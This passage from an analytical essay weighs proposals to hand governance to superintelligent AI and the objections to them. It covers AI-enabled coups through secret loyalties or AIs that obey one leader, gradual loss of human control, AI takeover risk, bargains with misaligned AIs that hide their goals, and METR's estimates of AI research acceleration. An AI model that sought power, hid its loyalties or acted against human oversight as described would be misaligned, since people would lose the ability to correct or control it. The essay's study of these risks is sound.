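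Adelstein proposes two ways to prevent power grabs. Governments could restrict who may build very influential AIs, as they restrict nuclear weapons, perhaps by running an international project. They could also require leading AIs from different companies to agree on a plan, while human and AI investigators looked for collusion. Requiring agreement would make a takeover harder, because a conspirator would have to corrupt every system instead of one. But only a few companies build leading AIs, so there might not be many to corrupt. People would also have to settle in advance who decides when the AIs disagree.

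### The right to decide

Someone could accept that AIs would govern better and still deny that they have any right to govern. The philosopher David Estlund called it a fallacy to infer that someone should be the boss because they are an expert. In his view, political power needs a justification that every reasonable person can accept, and reasonable people will disagree about whether an AI is a moral expert.

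Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives Adelstein more support. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people who follow it act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgement. A superhuman AI might easily pass that test. But Raz added that acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would let an expert choose the dose of a drug but not whom they marry, and deciding what humanity should become is in some ways like each of these choices.

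Adelstein doubts that democratic participation has much value beyond the good decisions it produces. He argues that nobody would require a vote by people who know nothing about cancer before developing a cancer treatment. That is true, but patients still have the right to refuse the treatment. He also thinks that if AIs are more likely than humans to protect digital minds, a handoff could benefit billions of beings for every human who loses political power, which would outweigh the loss. The same reasoning would justify a human dictator who would reliably do as much good, which many people will take as an objection.

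Adelstein's most attractive concession is to let humans keep the Solar System and a large share of other resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Common-sense morality mostly concerns life on and around Earth, so many people would get nearly everything they want, and they would still govern the places where they live. But like other moral trades, this one requires both sides to keep the bargain, and humans would have little power to enforce it against AIs that controlled billions of galaxies. Adelstein also acknowledges that most people might be horrified if the best use of those galaxies turned out to involve vast populations whose lives were barely worth living.

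### Strange conclusions

Even if the AIs were right about what is good, people who care about particular things, rather than whatever turns out to be good, might not want what the AIs recommended. Adelstein replies that the future's values will probably seem strange whoever is in charge. People can prevent change only by locking in present values, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. Otherwise values will drift, perhaps towards whatever spreads most easily, and he would rather have careful reasoning guide them.

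Adelstein also compares an unwelcome moral truth to learning that a drink you wanted contains poison. This comparison has the same limit as Yudkowsky's diamond example, because moral reflection might change what you ultimately want, not only how you get it. Adelstein answers that this problem affects few people, because those who believe in objective moral facts usually care about following them. If there are no such facts, his AIs would instead work out a compromise between human values.

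That answer won't satisfy people who think a society makes its norms by deliberating together, rather than merely discovering them. They think deliberating helps make the values people's own. If an AI correctly predicted the outcome of a long debate and imposed it, people would live under rules they had no part in making and might feel alienated from them. A moral realist can share some of this concern, because the moral truth may be compatible with many ways of living together, and people would still need to choose one.

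An AI could still help in such a debate, much as a good philosophy teacher helps students work out what they think. People could also decide together to let it settle certain questions, as they already do with courts and central banks. The deliberative view therefore allows some handoffs, but it rules out any that people haven't chosen and counts heavily against any they can't revise.

Deferring to AI for a long time could also make people worse at judging for themselves. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman warn that advanced AI may erode phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which people acquire by making decisions. After a century of leaving hard choices to AI, voters might have little idea when to overrule it, even if they still had the legal right to do so.

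### Who would be responsible?

In a speech to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight. He described machines as tools that feel neither joy nor pain, and argued that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes the speech's main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

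Adelstein would reject the claim that machines can't have experiences, at least for future digital minds, and nobody can currently settle that dispute. But the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the answer. If a conscious and well-meaning AI wrongly took away a town's water supply, the residents would still need somebody who could explain the decision, compensate them and lose the power to do it again. Courts can hold companies, which are already legal persons, to account by fining them and jailing their directors. It is unclear what would count as holding a superintelligence to account, especially if AIs also ran the courts.

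Defenders of a handoff can say that the people who approved it remain responsible, as a government is responsible for the officials it appoints. This is reasonable for the first few years but makes little sense after several generations, when everyone who approved the handoff is dead and nobody alive can reverse it.

The two men also disagree about what humanity lacks. Leo said people already know many of the ethical principles they need for AI, and the most urgent challenge may be building institutions that can apply them. Adelstein thinks nearly all the value of the future depends on moral questions that philosophers haven't answered. Leo is more convincing about the next few years, because a government doesn't need a theory of population ethics to decide that somebody must be accountable for an AI's mistakes. But people will have to face Adelstein's questions once they can fill galaxies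 with new minds.

### Taking authority back

Adelstein responds to the worry about lock-in by arguing that human control can be irreversible too. Humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods, and he doesn't think it's obvious that giving AIs power is riskier if people can later regain it. If a handoff comes early, he would like it to include a legal way for people to take back control, similar to a constitutional convention. He also wants developers to train AIs to worry about lock-in, which he says current models already do more than most people.

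People who keep power can still hand it to a superintelligence later, but once they have done so, they can take it back only if the AI lets them. This is true whatever the law says, because the AI may control the economy and the armed forces. An aligned AI would presumably honour a law that allowed people to regain control. But they would most need to regain it if they had been wrong about the AI's alignment, and then the legal process would probably fail.

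Letting people reverse the handoff could defeat part of its purpose. Adelstein wants a handoff partly because people ignore moral advice they dislike. If they could take back authority whenever they liked, they might do so the first time an AI closed the factory farms. The Forethought podcast discusses whether people should instead "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors tie him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Odysseus had good reason to expect his judgement to fail only briefly, and his crew untied him once the ship had passed.

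A temporary handoff would be closer to his arrangement. A government could give an AI authority over one kind of decision for ten years, require a new vote to renew it, and keep people in practice at making those decisions themselves. It could start with decisions that are urgent but easy to undo. Allocating galaxies is neither urgent nor easy to undo, so people could keep a veto over it for decades and lose very little by waiting.

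## What has to be settled before superhuman advice arrives

People can take decades to divide up the galaxies, but they can't wait that long to decide who will control the first superintelligence. Whoever controls it will decide what to ask it and whether to follow the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a test for which problems people can leave to aligned superintelligence and which they have to work on beforehand.

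A sceptic might argue that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for now. If superintelligence turns out to be misaligned, it will take over, and any plans for space law or the rights of digital minds will have been wasted. If it turns out to be aligned, people can ask it for better plans than they could have made themselves.

The sceptic is right about many problems. If AI will soon be far better than chemists at finding drugs, a drug that a chemist finds without AI today helps patients only until AI would have found it anyway. Those patients matter, but the work makes little difference afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse say much the same about nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. They want a few people to develop expertise in it now but see limited value in doing more.

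Drug discovery suits the sceptic's argument because the search doesn't get harder while people wait, and because almost everybody wants it to succeed. Political problems often have neither feature. The second half of the dilemma also omits a step, since an aligned superintelligence does what its users intend, and those users might be a small group that has just taken over a country.

### Where waiting fails

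Some problems arrive before AI can help solve them. AI that can flood a country with persuasive falsehoods may exist years before AI that can help a government cope with them. Attempts by people to seize power could also come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to precede an AI takeover, because AIs can take power more easily when they are helping people who already have some. If such an attempt succeeded, the winners would control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. People can sometimes delay a problem until help is available, which is the purpose of a moratorium on interstellar launches.

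Precedents are another reason to act early. Governments are working out norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how large their drone armies become. A superintelligence could write better rules later, but by then countries would already have built the drones.

Institutions are also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological change into less than a decade, while people still think and negotiate at the usual speed. They compare this to living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

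Superintelligence could give officials excellent analysis in seconds, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten treaty talks or a four-year term of office. Voters and company boards who want responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives may have to choose them years in advance.

People are also deciding now what sort of help their successors will get. Developers can train an adviser to flatter a politician or to challenge her, and to do whatever helps her career or to refuse harmful requests. They can sell it to everyone or keep it for themselves. Even good advice may not reach the people who need it. In 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the public. Changing the procurement rules takes time, and officials can't use a superintelligence to speed up the process until they're allowed to consult one.

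### A bargain that works only in advance

The US and China could each promise that, if it develops superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both might agree to this, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them.

Suppose the value of a share of resources is its square root, so that everything is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. A sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20. A country with a 20% chance of winning the race therefore more than doubles its expected value by signing an agreement that guarantees it 20%. The favourite also gains, since a sure 80% is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80.

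After the favourite has won, sharing would lower the value it gets from 1 to 0.89. It would then have no reason to make such a deal, and some reason to break one it had already made. Signing is still worthwhile for the underdog if the favourite is more than about 31% likely to share, assuming the underdog would keep its own promise and would get nothing if the favourite broke its promise.

Overconfidence is a bigger obstacle. Given these values, a country that thinks it has a probability p of winning will accept any share above p². If each side gives itself a 70% chance, each needs 49% and they can barely agree, but at 75% each needs 56% and no division will satisfy both.

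The bargain also depends on the assumption that a government values resources by the square root of their amount. A government that valued them in direct proportion to their amount would be indifferent between a guaranteed 20% of all resources and a one-in-five chance of getting everything, and a ruler who wanted above all to dominate might prefer the gamble.

The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone in the US might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer which people AI could make very powerful, those people will have more reason and more means to oppose restrictions that would prevent such a takeover.

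### How AI could make a decision last

Missing one of these opportunities would matter less if later generations could correct the mistake. So far they have usually been able to, because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, and new inventions disrupt the existing order. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove all these sources of change.

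He draws on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman about how a dominant government could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that AI, or others loyal to the constitution, control of the police and the army. It would store copies of the AI in several places so no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working AIs learned and changed, the government would start up an original copy to check that they still had the same goal, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant. The treaty bots that might enforce a ban on launches could preserve any other agreement between rivals in the same way.

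This scheme needs AI that stays aligned for a very long time. That is a further problem for the sceptic, because solving alignment, which was supposed to let people fix everything else later, would also enable a government to stop them from doing so.

Values could last even without a written constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A ruler who could design new citizens to be loyal wouldn't have to spy on them. Even well-meaning parents might end moral progress if they could choose their children's values. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and moral progress may work similarly.

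A LessWrong reader of *Is there anything we can do*, a shorter version of MacAskill's argument, thought that designing new beings and people altering themselves would make society less stable. That seems right if millions of people have the technology and use it in different ways, since values could change faster than through births and deaths. MacAskill's prediction of more stability is more plausible if only one ruler has it.

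A regime may not need any of these technologies when it first takes power. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold on for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the regime would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods.

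MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how valuable the future will be. He attributes most of that to causes other than extinction and AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and he isn't confident that any of the events will happen. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls the main argument of his series surprisingly robust but complains of excessive speculation. The figure of a third is an example of such speculation. The case for acting early doesn't depend on that figure, because a 5% chance that somebody makes a bad constitution permanent would justify a good deal of work.

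### How the deliberators could disappear

A coup has always needed many people's cooperation, which they can withhold, as when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could make that cooperation unnecessary, which MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). A leader could insist on AI systems that obey him personally instead of his office. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons.

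A coup doesn't settle everything at once, because the dictator might still consult a wide range of advisers or give up power later. But the argument for deferral assumes that a whole society will deliberate, with people correcting one another's errors, and after a coup, whether errors get corrected depends on one person's willingness to listen.

People could also lose their influence without anybody seizing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss work by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues on how competition might cause this. A firm whose directors insist on reading every proposal may lose business to one that lets an AI decide. Ministries and armies face similar pressure. Each step may be sensible and voluntary, but together they can leave people with little control. If people handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, after 20 years they would make only about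 12% of the decisions they make now.

In that world, people could still debate philosophy freely and might even reach excellent conclusions. But the economy and the government would no longer depend on people, and nobody would need to act on those conclusions. A slow loss of influence may also be harder to resist than a coup, because nobody has to break the law at any point.

### What later deliberators would need

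Deferral works only if later people can deliberate and their conclusions have some effect. So humanity has to survive, and power has to stay dispersed enough that no group can end the discussion. People need wide access to advice they have reason to trust, freedom to disagree with it, and rules they can change when they learn something. They also have to want to reflect. Prosperity, one of MacAskill's societal primary goods, would help, but people can deliberate without much of it.

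MacAskill's essay suggests measures for most of these, though he warns that he hasn't examined them closely and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. Forethought's 2026 list, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, describes eight projects that somebody could start.

**Survival.** Letting outsiders examine advanced AI is one of the more direct ways to improve humanity's chances of survival, and it made some progress in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal evidence about the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

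Another proposal is to make deals with misaligned AIs while they are still too weak to take over. An AI might admit that its goals differ from its developers' if it expected a reward for doing so. Suppose it has a 10% chance of seizing all resources, and the value it places on resources grows with their square root. A guaranteed 1% of resources would then be worth as much to it as the attempt. An AI that valued resources proportionally would want 10%. Either AI would have to believe that people would pay, so Forethought proposes an organisation that never lies to AIs, builds a reputation through small deals and holds the money in trust. Forethought wasn't working on this project itself when it published the proposal.

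**Dispersed power.** Developers can train AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and auditors can search them for hidden loyalties. Armed forces can buy AI from several companies so no single supplier controls everything. Some of this work has begun. The constitution Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour has a section on preserving important societal structures, and Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, a funding appeal, listed further research on AI-enabled coups among its likely topics for 2026.

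International plans have done less well. If several governments developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, they could keep one another in check. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how this might work, but most of it comes from research that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

AI researchers have power while companies still need them, but they will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs. Before then, they could jointly promise to leave any company or government project that crossed certain lines, for example by refusing to make its AI obey the law. In 2026, Forethought was still looking for somebody to organise such a coalition.

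Many people will need AI advice they can trust. Forethought is working on how to evaluate AI character. Evaluators would check whether models follow their developers' published specifications, including in long conversations and when a user asks for help with something like a power grab. MacAskill also suggests an agency that rates models on how well they help users form accurate beliefs.

Improving the advice itself is harder. Forethought thinks that getting AI to reason well about large strategic questions even three to six months earlier could matter enormously, and would spend well over $100 million on computing to achieve this at the right moment. But good training examples are scarce. One group has collected thoughtful people's ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments, but Forethought estimates that training would need dozens of times as many. The TASTE experiment suggests that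 more ratings may not be enough, since even specialists in AI safety often disagreed about which proposals were better.

**Freedom to dissent.** MacAskill recommends communication tools that people could keep using under a government with very capable AI censors. Forethought's 2026 project list includes nothing of this kind, though it favours ideas that may be new to its readers. It does include systems that compare public figures' promises and predictions with what happened, and auditing tools that let outsiders check an institution without exposing legitimate secrets. These would give critics better information but would not protect them from arrest.

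**Reversible rules.** Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. MacAskill proposes something similar for major new laws and institutions, at least on questions nobody can answer yet, such as AI rights and the use of space. If AIs do most of the thinking, a law could expire after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years.

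His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent ones started five years later and took another four to produce results. Other countries found it easier to join because the US wasn't asking them to accept its terms for ever. One tentative idea from Forethought's 2026 research fellowship on space governance is a moratorium on interstellar travel that would lapse on a set date, such as 2100.

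**Willingness to reflect** may be the hardest condition to bring about deliberately. Forethought expects that within a year or two many people will have an "AI chief of staff" that manages their work and private lives. It would like somebody to build one that encourages users to act on their more considered values, but that product would have to compete with assistants that simply follow instructions.

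MacAskill would also like AIs to be uncertain about morality and to want whatever is good, so that they could pass on some of that attitude to the people they advise. He doesn't expect companies to build such AIs. Businesses want models that give predictable answers and avoid controversy, and an AI that is unsure about ethics might do neither and might also be harder to control.

### How short the time may be

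Most of this work was at an early stage in late 2026, while AI was improving unusually fast. From August to October, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models.

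According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

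The estimate is uncertain, as other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 if models from all developers are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind some of the assessment's main conclusions.

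Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more productive researchers' labour would have to become to double the rate of AI progress. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Discoveries also get harder as people use up the easy ones, so she guesses the present figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

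Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation of this trend, which she describes as naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is very sensitive to the starting point. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the first steps of her reasoning imply that labour is about three times as productive, which is a much weaker basis for expecting an explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found METR's result unsurprising, but reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

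Even the less dramatic possibilities leave little time for diplomacy. If progress ran at twice the old pace, ten years' worth would take five years. If the pace then doubled every year, it would take two and a half. By comparison, Intelsat took nine years to get from its interim agreements to permanent ones.

METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, so its estimate doesn't show that AI is improving at ethics or long-range strategy at the same rate. Slower progress in those areas could make the problem worse. Breaking into a rival's computers is a well-specified task, unlike advising on the rights of digital minds, so the abilities that help someone seize power may develop before the advice people were waiting for.

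People may also be slow to recognise that the critical period has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to tell when a trigger has been met, and suggests that a government waiting for one could lose months. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR thought it plausible that July's models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

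MacAskill would also like to slow the intelligence explosion down. Countries would be tempted to cheat on such an agreement, but he thinks they could probably detect cheating by spying and respond in kind, which makes cooperation easier than if each country had to choose only once. More surprisingly, he and Moorhouse suggest speeding up some AI progress now. If developers found the easy improvements early, fewer would be left to arrive all at once later, and people would have longer to use good AI advice before the fastest changes. But this would be a bad bet if the fastest period has already started, and METR's estimate makes that more likely than it seemed in 2025.

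### The case against settling things early

People who make rules before they understand a problem may preserve their own ignorance. The Outer Space Treaty repeatedly mentions "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though the others were an afterthought, but they contain vastly more resources than the Moon. Governments have left the treaty essentially unchanged for nearly 60 years. Giving digital minds rights too early could help misaligned AIs gain power, but if the law treats digital minds as property, their owners will get used to the profits and resist any change.

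Expiry dates work well for rules that divide things up, but poorly for the protections that deliberation needs. Those protections would be at risk at every renewal, and a would-be autocrat would know when to attack them. A law on mining asteroids could safely lapse after 20 years, but a law that stops one company from controlling the army probably shouldn't have an expiry date.

The sceptic can also say that later AI labour will far exceed whatever people do now. Forethought itself wants a plan to increase research on large strategic questions a hundredfold. If that happens, a scholar's year of work today will equal less than four days of research at the later rate. Someone writing a theory of digital rights for superintelligent readers should probably save the money and pay AIs to do it later.

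That objection is strong against early research but much weaker against early action. A future AI could reproduce a scholar's theory in an afternoon, but it couldn't go back and sign a treaty before the race had a winner, or elect a different president. Some early research is still useful because people need it to act. Negotiators need a draft before they can sign a treaty, and officials who have never heard the arguments may not recognise good advice.

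MacAskill raises a more uncomfortable objection to dispersing power. Suppose the future goes well only if people get five questions right, and a different group decides each one with a 60% chance of success. The chance that all five groups succeed is about 8%. A single ruler with a 20% chance of getting all five right and an 80% chance of getting all five wrong would give the future a better chance of going well, despite being much less reliable on each question.

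This depends on the ruler's successes being correlated. With an independent 50% chance on each question, he would get all five right only about 3% of the time. The example also assumes that one mistake ruins everything and that separate groups can't trade or learn from one another. MacAskill still favours strategies that distribute power. He advises people who hope to gain power to doubt both that they would use it as nobly as they expect and that they can identify the responsible actors.

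Some protective measures could create the dangers they are meant to prevent. Helping democracies build AI faster might stop an autocracy from dominating the world, or it might make an arms race worse. A single international project could slow development, but whoever captured it would have no rivals. The sceptic's advice to wait for better judgement is somewhat persuasive for measures like these, but that judgement would have to come before the race was over.

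Research on space governance requires a smaller investment. Forethought is less confident about it than about its other projects, because space may become important only late in the intelligence explosion, when AI could do the research. But if a company started claiming asteroids before then, governments would need some people who had already thought about how to respond.
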